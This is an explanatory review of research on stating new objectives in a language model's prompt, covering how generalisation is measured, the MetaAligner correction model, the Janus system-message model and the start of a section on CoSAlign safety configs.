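# Stating a new objective in the prompt: do language models follow preferences they were not trained on?

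## What it means to state an objective in the prompt, and how generalisation is tested

A language model writes text in response to an input, the prompt, and its answer to a question can change a good deal depending on what else the prompt contains. In in-context specification, a user or developer uses the prompt to tell the model what they want, by description or by examples, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). An objective is any quality that a response should have. For example, someone who asks whether cities should charge drivers for entering the centre might add "be brief and give both sides", which states two objectives, brevity and balance. A developer who wants every answer in a product to have these qualities can put the same words in the system prompt, the part of the input that sets standing instructions for a conversation.

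The other way to get brief, balanced answers is fine-tuning, or further training that changes the model's weights. The developer collects questions, generates several answers to each, asks people to mark the short and even-handed ones, and trains the model on the result. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) points out that doing this separately for each person's preferences requires new data and new training runs, and that the cost grows with the size of the model. Adding a sentence to the prompt costs almost nothing, and the developer can rewrite it at any time. But it works only if earlier training has left the model able to act on it. An unseen objective is one whose description did not occur in the training that taught the model to follow objectives. Whether the model can act on such an objective is an empirical question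 that is easy to answer wrongly.

### The models and the measurements

The policy model writes the response. A correction model rewrites another model's finished response to serve stated objectives. In *MetaAligner*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built one that reads those objectives from its prompt. A reward model scores or ranks responses, often to train another model. A guardrail model decides whether a text breaks a content policy. Most classify text using a fixed list of risks, but in *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested models that read the content policy from the prompt, so a gaming forum could write its own rule about posts on cheating.

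The instruction "Be brief and give both sides" means something different for each type of model. A policy model has to write a short, balanced answer, while a correction model has to shorten a long answer and perhaps add the missing side. A reward model should rank a short, balanced answer above a long, one-sided one. A guardrail model would treat the instruction as a rule and a one-sided answer as a violation.

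Fine-tuning for qualities like these commonly uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same query and a label for the better one. A reward model trained on such pairs usually gives each response a score r and models the probability that response A beats response B as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model itself to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

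In either case the label carries little information. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a preferred answer that cites primary sources, explains them more clearly and is also longer than its rival. The label doesn't specify which of these three differences training should reinforce. A written objective does name the quality, but it leaves open how much of it the user wants and what it looks like in a given answer.

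Researchers often compare methods by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a response to a fixed alternative, such as a benchmark's reference answer. Some papers count ties as wins, which raises the figure. The judge may be a person, but more often it is a language model, called an LLM judge, because that is cheaper. An LLM judge returns a score or a verdict. People agree on which of two responses is better only about 65% of the time, according to figures collected from earlier work in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). They disagree partly because the query seldom reveals who is asking or why.

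### Descriptions and examples

Papers in this area often credit their results to "in-context learning", a term with a narrow and a wide use. In the narrow use, it means picking up a task from worked examples in the prompt, such as several English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word to translate. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argued for a much wider use that includes any context that helps a model predict what comes later, such as instructions and role descriptions. On that reading, the term covers every change in behaviour that the prompt alone causes. A prompt with a description and no worked examples, usually called zero-shot, is then a special case.

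The wide use is acceptable, but a result obtained with examples does not show that a description would produce the same result. Examples give the model surface features to copy, which a description alone does not. Three brief, balanced sample answers, for instance, also show a tone, a layout and a typical length, and a model can copy these without understanding the idea of balance.

Some evidence from inside the models also suggests that an instruction and a set of examples are not equivalent ways of making the same request. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) prompted small open models to do simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, using either examples or instructions. For each kind of prompt, they identified the 20 attention heads (components that carry information from one part of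 a text to another) with the largest causal effect on success. The two sets shared 7 heads in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters and only 4 in those with 8 billion. Naming capitals is very different from writing a fair answer about road pricing, so this is indirect support at best.

### Three degrees of novelty

"Unseen" can mean several things, and claims about generalisation are hard to compare until one knows which is meant.

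The mildest case is a new combination of familiar objectives. For example, a model has learned to be brief and to be balanced, but was never trained to do both at once. It needs no new concept, but it may have to compromise, since presenting both sides makes an answer longer.

It is harder for a model to follow a new objective, even one similar to those it was trained on. Suppose it was trained on brevity, clarity and politeness, and the objective in the prompt is now an answer that a twelve-year-old could read. The model has to work out from that description what makes an answer readable at that age. Its training on clarity helps a good deal, because much of what makes an answer clear also makes it readable for a child.

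In a reversal, the prompt asks for something that training penalised, such as a wrong answer to a quiz question or an essay with no paragraph breaks, so the model must both understand the request and override a habit. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, studied this in Qwen3.5 models of five sizes. They gave each model the same multiple-choice questions under two instructions, to select the correct option and to select an incorrect one. Their main measure is how often a model chose the correct option when told not to, among the questions it got right under the ordinary instruction. On a set of reading-comprehension questions for middle-school pupils, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, did so 95.7% of the time, and the largest, with 27 billion, did so 4.2% of the time. But when the instruction was to return twice the answer to an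 arithmetic problem, the largest model reverted to the plain answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model on one of the three datasets.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,012 questions whose instructions go against the conventions of training data. Several of the models tested ranked lower on it than on IFEval, an established test of ordinary instructions. Scores also varied widely within single models. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, since superseded, scored 85% on English questions that asked for code without comments and 22% on those that asked for deliberately incorrect answers. How well a model follows instructions that go against its training therefore varies, presumably with how strongly it was trained to do the opposite.

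The wording of an objective does not always show how it relates to a model's training. Lee and colleagues noted that training on generic preference data tends to make models verbose, and *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a common bias in which reward models fail to tell a correct, concise response from an incorrect one with more detail and formatting. For a model trained against such a reward model, even a familiar request like "Be brief" partly reverses what training rewarded.

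A good result at one of these degrees of generalisation is therefore weak evidence about the next. A model that handles new combinations may only be combining behaviours it was trained on. A model that handles new objectives of a familiar kind may be giving better answers in general, rather than answers tailored to the description. This second possibility causes most of the difficulty in measurement.

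### General improvement and the stated objective

An edit that improves a response will usually raise its score on any objective the judge considers good. Suppose a policy model's answers have a 40% win rate on brevity against a set of reference answers, and the rate rises to 60% after a correction model rewrites them with "make this briefer" in its prompt. To measure how much of that 20-point gain comes from stating the objective, the experimenter can run the same correction model on the same answers with a prompt that asks for an improvement but doesn't mention brevity. If the win rate is then 55%, 15 of the 20 points came from correction in general and only 5 from stating the objective. Even those 5 may be noise, because if each rate rested on 300 independent comparisons, the standard error of the difference between the 60% and 55% rates would be about 4 points.

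The 15 points could have two explanations. The unprompted edit may have shortened the answers, since cutting repetition is an ordinary way to improve a text. Or the answers may be no shorter, and the judge may have scored them higher on brevity because they read better overall. Research on human raters calls this the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the scores for particular qualities. A comparison with the uncorrected answers includes both effects. Using the control run as the baseline removes them from the estimate, as long as the judge and its instructions stay the same.

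This is a realistic worry. When Yang and colleagues asked their correction model to improve only instruction following, the scores for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness rose too. There is also direct evidence that LLM judges do not keep criteria separate. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had judges give an overall preference along with separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. The style scores tracked the overall result perfectly, while conciseness was only weakly related to it. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) measures how much of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts can be explained by its own scores on the stated criteria. The share ranges from 10% for one judge to 74% for another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using LLMs as judges, adds that judges frequently apply their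 own reading of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt.

One common precaution is to have the judge score one criterion at a time, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) adopts as its main procedure for this reason. How much halo remains in current judges is uncertain. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found no credible sign that LLM judges were more prone to halo than the more halo-prone of two human raters, but it leaves the question open.

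Wang and colleagues tried to separate the influence of the criterion from that of general quality by scoring every response twice, once with a judge that is given the criterion and once with a judge that is not. For a pair of responses, let A be the gap between their scores on the criterion and B the gap in general quality. Wang and colleagues divide A by the larger of A and B, and discard pairs for which the ratio is below 0.6. Two answers that differ by 3 points on citing sources and by 6 points overall get 0.5 and are discarded, because something other than the citations evidently accounts for much of the difference. They acknowledge that the same underlying model does both kinds of judging, so the two scores may share its biases. They also keep only pairs in which the response that meets the criterion is better overall. This rule is sensible for building training data but would be wrong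 for testing whether a model responds to a stated objective, because a test needs cases in which the response that better meets the objective is worse overall.

### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test changes only the stated objective and checks that the output changes as it should. For example, "be brief" becomes "be thorough", while the question and the response to be corrected, or the pair of responses to be ranked, stay the same. A model that merely improves answers will do much the same under both instructions, so it will fail the test.

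Pitis and colleagues built a dataset on this principle for models that score responses, with more than 20,000 items arranged in pairs. In one pair, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Under one criterion the better essay is the one with verified nutritional and historical facts, and under the other it is the one that considers the economic effect on the food industry. Both items use the same two essays, but the correct preference flips. A scoring model that ignores the criterion must rank the essays the same way both times, so it gets one item right and the other wrong, and its accuracy over the whole dataset is 50% however well it judges general quality. Pitis and colleagues contrast this with the one earlier dataset of the kind, in which the correct preference was mostly the same with or without the stated context, so a model could do well without using the context.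 On the new data, existing models did better with the added context but did not always give it full weight.

Farajidizaji and Raina's multiple-choice experiment uses the same design for models that answer questions, since only the instruction line differs between its two conditions. It also shows that without the second condition, a model that ignores the instruction to answer incorrectly looks accurate if every output is scored against the correct answer.

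The counterfactual test can also show that a model responds to the instruction more than a simple control run suggests. To continue with the invented figures, suppose that telling the correction model to make the answers more thorough lowers the win rate on brevity to 30%. Changing the instruction has then moved the win rate by 30 points, from 60% to 30%, even though asking for brevity raised it only 5 points above the uninstructed result. The model's ordinary edits were already making answers shorter, so the instruction could add little. The 5-point difference measures what a developer gains by asking this model for brevity, while the 30-point difference measures how much the model's output depends on what the prompt asks for.

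Some objectives have no opposite suitable for testing. Brevity can be reversed with "Be thorough", but few developers would want to test honesty by asking for lies, and a model that refused to lie would fail the test whether or not it understood the objective. The experimenter can substitute an unrelated objective instead, but this is a weaker check. An answer can also change in the right direction and still be poor. A model told to be brief and give both sides may shorten its answer by dropping one side, which would count as a success if only brevity were scored.

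## MetaAligner: a correction model given objectives it was not trained on

In 2024, Yang and colleagues trained a correction model, MetaAligner, to edit answers according to written descriptions of a few objectives. They then added descriptions of six other objectives to its prompt and reported that, for most versions of the model, each addition improved the answers on the objective it named. This is fair evidence that the model responds to a new description, but much weaker evidence about how much of the improvement the description causes.

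### From a fixed objective to a list in the prompt

MetaAligner extends the correction model in *Aligner* (2024). Aligner needs only the query and the text of another model's answer, so a developer can attach it to any policy model, including a commercial one whose weights are secret. It learns from pairs of worse and better answers, and those pairs determine what "better" means. An Aligner trained on short answers will shorten an essay on road charging, but its prompt has no place to ask for both sides. The developer has to collect new pairs and train it again to add that objective.

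MetaAligner's prompt contains the query, the answer to be edited and a list of objectives, each with a one-sentence description. Helpfulness, for instance, means that the response "should provide useful resources and suggestions to the user". It then instructs the model to edit the answer to improve it in these respects. To teach a model to use this list, Yang and colleagues needed training data in which the right edit changes with the list.

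### How one pair of answers becomes two lessons

MetaAligner's training data comes from existing preference datasets. Each item has a query, two responses and, for every objective, a mark that shows which response is better or that they tie. An algorithm groups the objectives by whether response 1 wins, response 2 wins or they tie, and each non-empty group becomes a training item. For the objectives on which response 1 wins, the prompt contains response 2 and the descriptions of those objectives, and the target is response 1. For the objectives on which response 2 wins, the responses swap places. For ties, the prompt asks for an edit that is equal on the listed objectives. The algorithm also shuffles the descriptions so that the model cannot rely on their order.

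The paper's worked example comes from HH-RLHF, a large public set of conversations that Yang and colleagues scored with reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. A user asks for cool countries to visit in Asia, gets a long list and then asks which one the assistant likes. Response 1 names Kolkata, or maybe Xi'an because it is "just a cool place to visit". Response 2 names Thailand and Japan, for their culture and history. Response 2 scores higher on helpfulness (0.37 against 0.12) and harmlessness (2.17 against 2.15), but lower on humour (0.29 against 0.43).

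This pair gives two training items. The first prompt contains the Kolkata answer and asks for more harmlessness and helpfulness, and its target is the answer about Thailand and Japan. The second prompt contains the answer about Thailand and Japan and asks for more humour, and its target is the Kolkata answer. The pair has no ties, so it adds nothing to the third group. With a single overall label, the model would have learned only one of these edits from the pair.

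The example also shows how noisy the training data can be. Neither answer is funny. The algorithm labels response 2 as more harmless, although the harmlessness scores differ by only 0.02. Under the logistic formula in the previous section, that difference means a 50.5% chance that the label is right.

Another limitation is that each pair has only one target. When the prompt contains the Kolkata answer, the target is the answer about Thailand and Japan, whatever objectives are listed. The model could therefore learn this pair without using the descriptions of the objectives. Training encourages it to use them only because, over many thousands of pairs, they help predict what kind of edit comes next. A stricter dataset would give the same query and weak answer two different targets, one for each objective. Datasets with several responses per query will contain some items like this, but the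 algorithm does not select for them.

### Three stages of training

In the first stage, the model learns to copy. Yang and colleagues take a random sample of the tied items and replace each target with the answer already in the prompt, which earlier work on correction models had found to be useful preparation. In the second stage, the model trains on the tied items with their real targets, which are different answers that are equally good on the listed objectives. Most preference methods ignore ties, but Yang and colleagues argue that they contain information about what matters for each objective. In the third stage, the model trains on the contrasting items, like the two from the Asia example, and learns to turn a worse answer into a better one.

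All three stages minimise the same loss, averaged over the training items:

−log δ_θ(y | q, y₀, O)

Here δ_θ is the probability that the corrector, with weights θ, gives to the target answer y when its prompt contains the query q, the weak answer y₀ and the objectives O. If the target has 20 words and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the loss is 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9. At 0.8 per word, the loss falls to about 4.5. The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning. Unlike the DPO loss, this loss has no term that directly lowers the probability of the worse answer. The weak answers come from the dataset, so the policy model doesn't have to run during training.

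Yang and colleagues left out each of the first two stages in turn to see what it contributes. They used the 7-billion-parameter corrector and UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 queries with preferences from GPT-4. The full procedure gave an average win rate of 49.8% over four objectives. This fell to 49.3% without the copying stage and to 46.3% without the ties. The larger drop may partly reflect less training, since leaving out the ties removes about 82,000 items.

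Training a corrector can take less processor time than changing the policy model itself. In the paper's comparison, reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards took 1,892 hours, and Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores in the prompt, took 247. The paper's headline saving of 93.63% is for the smallest corrector, which took 120 hours. The largest took 403. Unlike the other methods, a corrector needs no retraining when the developer switches to a new policy model, but it adds a second model that must run for every answer.

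### Six new objectives

Once the model is trained, a user can change the list of objectives by editing the prompt. The procedure doesn't limit the list to descriptions from the training data, so Yang and colleagues tried six others. For the corrector trained on UltraFeedback, the training objectives were instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The new objectives were for responses to be specific, factual, readable for laypeople, fair to different points of view, free of repetition and concise (which the paper calls "length"). A user who wanted a brief and balanced answer about road charging would need the objectives for concision and fairness.

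LLaMA2-Chat-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, answered 2,700 UltraFeedback queries. Correctors with 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters then edited its answers zero-shot. The list of objectives in their prompt began with the four they were trained on and grew by one new description at a time until it had ten objectives. For each objective, GPT-4 compared the edited answer with the dataset's reference answer. Ties don't count as wins, so a win rate slightly below 50% can still mean more wins than losses.

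Yang and colleagues report that the 7B corrector gained 25.17 points on specificity, 14.5 on factuality and 17.5 on readability. Its average win rate over the six new objectives was 48.5%, and the 13B corrector's was 61.25%. The 1.1B corrector improved little on most of the new objectives. The smaller correctors did especially badly on concision, while the 13B corrector did better. With 2,700 queries, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1 point, so gains of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance.

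Adding a description of fairness raised the fairness win rate of the two larger correctors but lowered their results on readability and factuality. Yang and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the objectives. That is plausible, because an answer with several points of view is harder to follow and contains more claims that a judge might dispute.

An earlier version of the paper describes a similar test on the analysis of mental health from social media posts. The corrector had been trained on correctness, informativeness and professionalism, and the new objectives were completeness, honesty and safety. The 7B corrector gained 40.7 points on completeness, 28.89 on honesty and 17.56 on safety. Averaged over the three new objectives, the gains were 12.7 points for the 1.1B corrector, 29.05 for the 7B and 36.69 for the 13B.

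In both tests, larger correctors did better on the new objectives, which suggests that the ability comes from the underlying language model. Each corrector was trained on only three or four descriptions, and the mental health data had about 8,700 training items in the published version. That is too little to teach a model to interpret descriptions in general. The underlying model presumably already had most of that skill, and correction training taught it to apply the skill to correcting answers. Its earlier training must have included requests for concise or readable text, so these objectives were new only to the correction training. If so, the 1.1B corrector mostly learned its trained descriptions as fixed signals. It did improve LLaMA2-Chat-70B's answers on all four trained objectives, by 6 to 17 points.

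### What the gains measure

The quoted gains are hard to interpret because the baseline is unclear. Yang and colleagues write only that they compare the results with "each of these objectives unaligned". That could mean LLaMA2-Chat-70B's original answers, or answers the corrector had already edited for the objectives listed before the new description was added. The whole gain would come from the new description only in the second case.

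Their figure shows both. It marks the win rate on each new objective before any new description is added to the prompt, and a dashed line tracks that rate as other descriptions are added. The caption does not make clear whether the marked answers have already been edited for the four trained objectives. The corresponding caption in the earlier version of the paper defines the marker as the win rate of the original, uncorrected answers. This favours the first reading, but neither version explicitly links the quoted gains to the marker. It is safest to treat 25 points as an upper limit on what the word "specific" and its description added.

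With all ten objectives in the prompt, the 7B corrector beat the original answers by an average of 14.25 points on the six new objectives, or 85.5 points in total. If the three quoted gains use the same baseline, they make up 57 of those points, and the other three objectives (fairness, repetition and concision) would have gained only about 9.5 points on average.

General improvement could account for a good part of these gains. The best evidence for this is another comparison in the paper, which Yang and colleagues use for a different purpose. They trained a 7B Aligner on instruction following alone and compared it with the 7B MetaAligner on answers by LLaMA2-Chat-7B. Subtracting MetaAligner's reported gains from its win rates gives the win rates of the original answers. On honesty, the original answers won 12% of comparisons. Aligner raised this to 44% without training on honesty labels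 or receiving a description of honesty, while MetaAligner, which had both, raised it to 48%. On helpfulness, the rate rose from 16% to 39% with Aligner and 44% with MetaAligner. The gap was wider on truthfulness, where the rate rose from 19% to 37% with Aligner and 56% with MetaAligner.

Over these three objectives, Aligner achieved nearly three quarters of MetaAligner's improvement without being given them. Honest answers probably tend to follow instructions well too, so training on one quality partly trains the other, and the judge's halo effect may add to this. The results on HH-RLHF are more favourable to stating objectives. An Aligner trained on helpfulness gained 8 points on humour, while MetaAligner gained 21. Humour is a better test of whether the model follows the request because it is not a by-product of general improvement.

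This matters for the new objectives because some of them are close to the trained ones. Factuality is described as being factually correct and free of invented statements. The corrector had already trained on honesty ("should not tell lies") and on truthfulness, described as making the full truth known. A corrector that ignored the word "factual" would probably still improve factuality. Specificity, described as giving facts and details, resembles helpfulness. Concision and fairness overlap less with the trained objectives, and concision may even conflict with the training data if the preferred answers there were long. Yang and colleagues do not quote individual gains for either.

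Two other observations do suggest that the corrector responds to the new descriptions. Yang and colleagues write that the win rate on an objective "surges" when its description enters the prompt and then stays stable. If the gains came only from general editing, they would appear as soon as the corrector edited anything, whether or not the description had been added. Adding "fairness" to the prompt also made answers less readable, which general improvement would not explain.

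The size of the effect is uncertain because GPT-4 was the judge. It received the same one-sentence description of each objective as the corrector, which keeps the test consistent but means a corrector can do well by making an answer resemble the description. An answer that says it will consider several points of view might win on fairness even if it treats one of them badly. GPT-4 had also supplied the UltraFeedback preferences from which the corrector learned, so its judgments shaped both the training and the test. The judge's prompt names the aspect to consider but does not include an instruction to set others aside. *Aligner* uses a stricter evaluation prompt, with instructions to treat usefulness and safety as separate and to disregard safety when comparing usefulness. A word count would have been a simple independent check on concision, and a standard readability formula could have done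 the same for readability.

Win rates were generally higher on the trained objectives than on the new ones, and Yang and colleagues conclude from this that supervised training remains more effective than a description alone. They may be right, but their comparison does not establish it, because the trained and new objectives are different qualities. Truthfulness may be easier to improve by editing than concision. To isolate the effect of training, they could have trained two correctors, one with truthfulness among its objectives and one without, and asked both for truthful answers.

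The test also lacks a counterfactual condition, such as one that replaces "concise" with "detailed". The test added every new description to a list that already contained the four trained ones, and all six new descriptions were of qualities that most judges would consider good. The paper comes closest to a counterfactual test in a trial of the trained objectives one at a time, on 1,200 queries. Scores on instruction following were higher when the prompt named only that objective than when it named any other single objective.

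Yang and colleagues acknowledge that six objectives are too few for a clear picture. They also warn that someone could describe a harmful objective, such as racism, and have the corrector rewrite answers to serve it. They did not test this, but the risk follows from the ability they claim, because a model that follows any description will follow a harmful one unless other training prevents it.

### Asking the policy model to revise its own answer

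Self-refinement uses no separate corrector. The policy model writes an answer and then revises it in response to a second prompt. Yang and colleagues tried this with LLaMA2-Chat-70B, using the same kind of prompt and the same descriptions as for MetaAligner. The table gives win rates in per cent. The figures for the original answers again come from subtracting the reported gains.

| Dataset and objective | Original answers | Self-refinement | MetaAligner 7B |
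|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness | 68.6 | 70.5 | 85.2 |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.4 |
| HH-RLHF: humour | 59.0 | 68.9 | 88.1 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following | 36.1 | 50.0 | 67.1 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 36.7 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 38.8 | 60.8 | 70.1 |
| UltraFeedback: helpfulness | 37.7 | 57.6 | 54.7 |

MetaAligner beat self-refinement on six of the seven objectives, using about a tenth of the compute needed to run the larger model again. Its margin ranged from 19 points on humour to less than 1 on honesty, and self-refinement won on UltraFeedback's helpfulness objective. The paper reports an average of 55.05% for self-refinement on UltraFeedback, but the four figures it gives average 57.8%. MetaAligner averaged 63.9%, so its lead on UltraFeedback is about 6 points rather than 9.

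The self-refinement column is more informative about unseen objectives. LLaMA2-Chat-70B had no training in correction, yet it gained 14 to 26 points on the four UltraFeedback objectives when its prompt described them. Some of this is again general improvement, since a second draft is often better than a first. But the large general model, with a description in its prompt, did almost as well as a specialised corrector that had trained on that description.

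The comparison covers only the objectives MetaAligner was trained on, where a specialised corrector should have its greatest advantage. Yang and colleagues report no self-refinement results for the six new objectives. They also do not report what happens if the new descriptions go straight into LLaMA2-Chat-70B's first prompt, the option that uses the least compute. Their results therefore do not show that a developer with a new objective is better off with a corrector.

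### Later correction models

Within the year, *PAD* (2024) introduced a rival method, which adjusts a model's output during generation, and compared it with MetaAligner and with simply writing the preference in the prompt. The test combined three qualities absent from PAD's training (expert, informative and creative) into eight preference profiles, and PAD had the highest win rate on all eight. PAD's own developers ran the comparison, and "informative" was not necessarily new to MetaAligner, whose mental health version had been trained on that objective. Still, the result suggests that MetaAligner's performance on new objectives could improve considerably.

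*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) also included MetaAligner among its 15 baselines. It describes MetaAligner's performance as "comparatively weak" on the general helpful assistant task, the only one where the comparison was possible. The study examines how well methods balance known objectives, so its result is more informative about the quality of MetaAligner's corrections than about whether they generalize to new objectives.

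Other work on correction does not address new objectives. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects an answer one sentence at a time, while the policy model is still writing it. The corrector copies good sentences and rewrites the others before the answer continues, so the policy model can build on corrected text and the corrector has less to do alone. Stream Aligner's training loss has the same form as MetaAligner's but without the list of objectives, so the training pairs again determine what counts as a good sentence. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) rewrites finished answers to personalise them, for models whose weights are inaccessible. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) is unrelated to MetaAligner despite its name. It uses a small network to set preference weights, and its experiments measure trade-offs between objectives under different weightings.

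It is unclear whether MetaAligner's result would hold with current models. Larger correctors followed new descriptions better, so a corrector built on a current model should do better still. But correction helped less when the original answers were stronger. The 7B corrector gained 36 points on honesty with answers from LLaMA2-Chat-7B, 27 with those from LLaMA2-Chat-70B and 21 with those from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. In the mental health tests, even the 13B corrector lowered the scores of a specialised 33-billion-parameter model by 8 points each on two of nine tasks, detecting depression and detecting loneliness. A current policy model may also need less outside help to follow a new description, so a repeat of the experiment would have to let that model revise its own answers under the same six descriptions.

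## Janus and CoSAlign: training models to follow preferences in the system prompt

A developer can avoid needing a second model by training the policy model itself to act on descriptions in its system prompt. Lee and colleagues (2024) trained Janus, a model with 7 billion parameters, on system prompts that describe how to write the answer. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models on system prompts that state which risky content a deployment allows. They call their training method CoSAlign.

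Both teams began with open models that were poor at following system prompts that state preferences, and trained them on many varied examples of such prompts. The models then scored higher on prompts that were not in the training data. It is less clear whether they learned to follow the prompt or simply to write better answers. The evidence that they learned to follow the prompt is stronger for CoSAlign, because its test subtracts points when a helpful answer breaks the stated rules.

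### Three messages for every instruction

Lee and colleagues write that in their early experiments open models, unlike commercial ones, failed to adapt to new system messages. They give no figures. They suspect the cause was training with a single generic message, such as "You are a helpful assistant", which would do little to train a model to use system messages.

They needed more preferences than anyone could write by hand, so they generated them from general to specific. At the top are four dimensions: style, the reader's background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. Under these they wrote 18 subdimensions, such as tone and conciseness, and 107 values. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo received a random selection of these values as an example and wrote a new set to suit the instruction, with one value per dimension. It then turned the new set into a system message and wrote an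 answer that followed that message.

One instruction is to write a Python function that tells which of two strings is longer. Under the generated values, the answer should focus on code, suit a reader who knows basic programming, offer more than one solution and address the ethics of coding. The system message restates these preferences in prose addressed to "an adept Python mentor", and the target answer gives a one-line function followed by a more informative version.

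When Lee and colleagues let GPT-4 Turbo invent preferences freely on ten samples, some of the preferences were irrelevant to the task. For example, a maths problem that mentioned apples received a preference about nutrition. Other preferences revealed the solution.

The instructions came from five existing datasets with 1.27 million items in total. Lee and colleagues removed duplicates, sampled from the rest, and filtered out instructions that already assigned the model a role, which left about 66,000. For each instruction, they generated three different system messages and an answer to each message. The resulting dataset, the Multifaceted Collection, has about 197,000 system messages.

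Each instruction comes with three messages, each with a different target answer, so in principle the model needs the message to predict the right answer. MetaAligner's training data lacked this safeguard. The design also yields preference pairs in which the chosen answer follows the message in the prompt and the rejected answer follows one of the other two. Both answers may be equally good in general, so the label mostly reflects how well each fits the message.

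The measured benefit is smaller than we would expect from this argument. On a scale of 1 to 5, a version of Janus trained with one message per instruction averaged 4.14 on the new messages, and the full version averaged 4.17. Applying DPO to the one-message version, with the pairs just described, raised its average to 4.24. That fits the idea that direct contrast between messages helps, although DPO can also raise scores for other reasons.

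A reward model trained on the same pairs learned to give high scores to answers that merely paraphrased the system message. Lee and colleagues found that further training on general helpfulness data prevented this.

### The test on 921 new messages

For the test, Lee and colleagues took 315 instructions from five established benchmarks and had GPT-4 Turbo write three new system messages for each. It also wrote a reference answer for every message and four scoring rubrics, one per dimension. Nine human annotators checked the material, and 921 of the 945 items remained. This filter was lenient, since it removed only 2.5% of the items even though the annotators had judged that 23.7% of the reference answers followed the user's instruction but not the system message, and that 6.3% were poor.

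Human judges then compared Janus's answers with those of three other models. Janus won or tied in 75.2% of comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct, 72.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% with GPT-4. A tie counted only if both answers were good. The judges saw one message per instruction, so each rate comes from 315 comparisons and has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The paper's introduction reports lower "win rates" of 74.8%, 70.8% and 57.9%, and doesn't explain the difference.

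GPT-4 Turbo graded answers to all 921 messages. Janus scored 4.17, compared with 3.93 for Mistral 7B Instruct, 3.91 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4.10 for GPT-4. But Llama 3 Instruct 8B, an open model without this training, also scored 4.10, and its 70-billion-parameter version scored 4.39, higher than any version of Janus. By this measure, some open models of 2024 already followed new style preferences about as well as the commercial ones.

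The most informative ablation varied the training data and kept the test the same:

| System messages in training | Answers in training | Score on new messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 |
| Generic | Generally helpful | 3.87 |
| None | Written for varied messages | 4.01 |
| Varied | Written for varied messages | 4.17 |

The third model was trained on the tailored answers without the messages they were tailored to, so it could not have learned to connect the two. It still achieved 0.13 of the total gain of 0.29. The remaining 0.16 came from including the messages and is the best estimate of what training to follow them added.

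Another ablation removed the system messages at test time, so the models had to answer without knowing the preferences, but the judge still used the same rubrics. Janus's score fell only slightly, as did GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral 7B Instruct's fell substantially, even though that model is supposedly poor at following system messages. Lee and colleagues take the small drop as a sign that Janus is robust. But it also means that Janus can get most of its score without the system message, presumably because its usual answers already have the detail and care that many of the messages ask for.

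The paper comes closest to a counterfactual test when it measures how much a model's answers to one instruction differ across its three system messages. It uses ROUGE-L, which scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words they share in the same order. Janus's answers had an average similarity of 0.23, against 0.26 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.28 for GPT-4 Turbo. Janus's answers therefore varied more, but they did not necessarily follow the preferences in the messages more closely. Some of the variation is also random, and the paper gives no similarity score for two answers to the same message. A better test would use the existing rubrics to score each answer twice, first against the rubric for its own message and then against the rubric for one of the other two.

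### How unseen the new messages were

Lee and colleagues also used ROUGE-L to compare the test messages with the training messages. The average similarity was 0.17, lower than the 0.21 between the preference descriptions for a single training instruction. They conclude that the test preferences are new.

This rules out copied wording but not preferences that mean the same thing in different words. "Avoid jargon and assume no prior knowledge" and "write for a complete beginner in plain words" share no words, so their ROUGE-L score is 0, although they mean nearly the same thing. With nearly 200,000 messages in training, many test preferences are probably very similar in meaning to one the model was trained on. Comparing meanings, using human readers or a model that represents sentences as vectors, would have been more informative.

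The way the messages were made is another reason for doubt. The same version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training and test messages by a similar procedure, using the same four dimensions. Most test messages therefore probably combine familiar preferences in new ways or state new preferences of a familiar kind, and few are likely to reverse what a model learned in training. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote Janus's training answers, the reference answers and the rubrics, and then did the automatic scoring, so a model that had learned to write like GPT-4 Turbo had an advantage at every step. The human comparisons only reduce this problem, because the judges used the same rubrics and reference answers.

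### Safety configs and how CoSA scores them

Zhang and colleagues applied the same general idea to content that models usually refuse to produce. In their framework, Controllable Safety Alignment (CoSA), the system prompt begins with a safety config, which describes in ordinary language what content a deployment allows and forbids. A games company and a children's book publisher can then use the same model with different rules.

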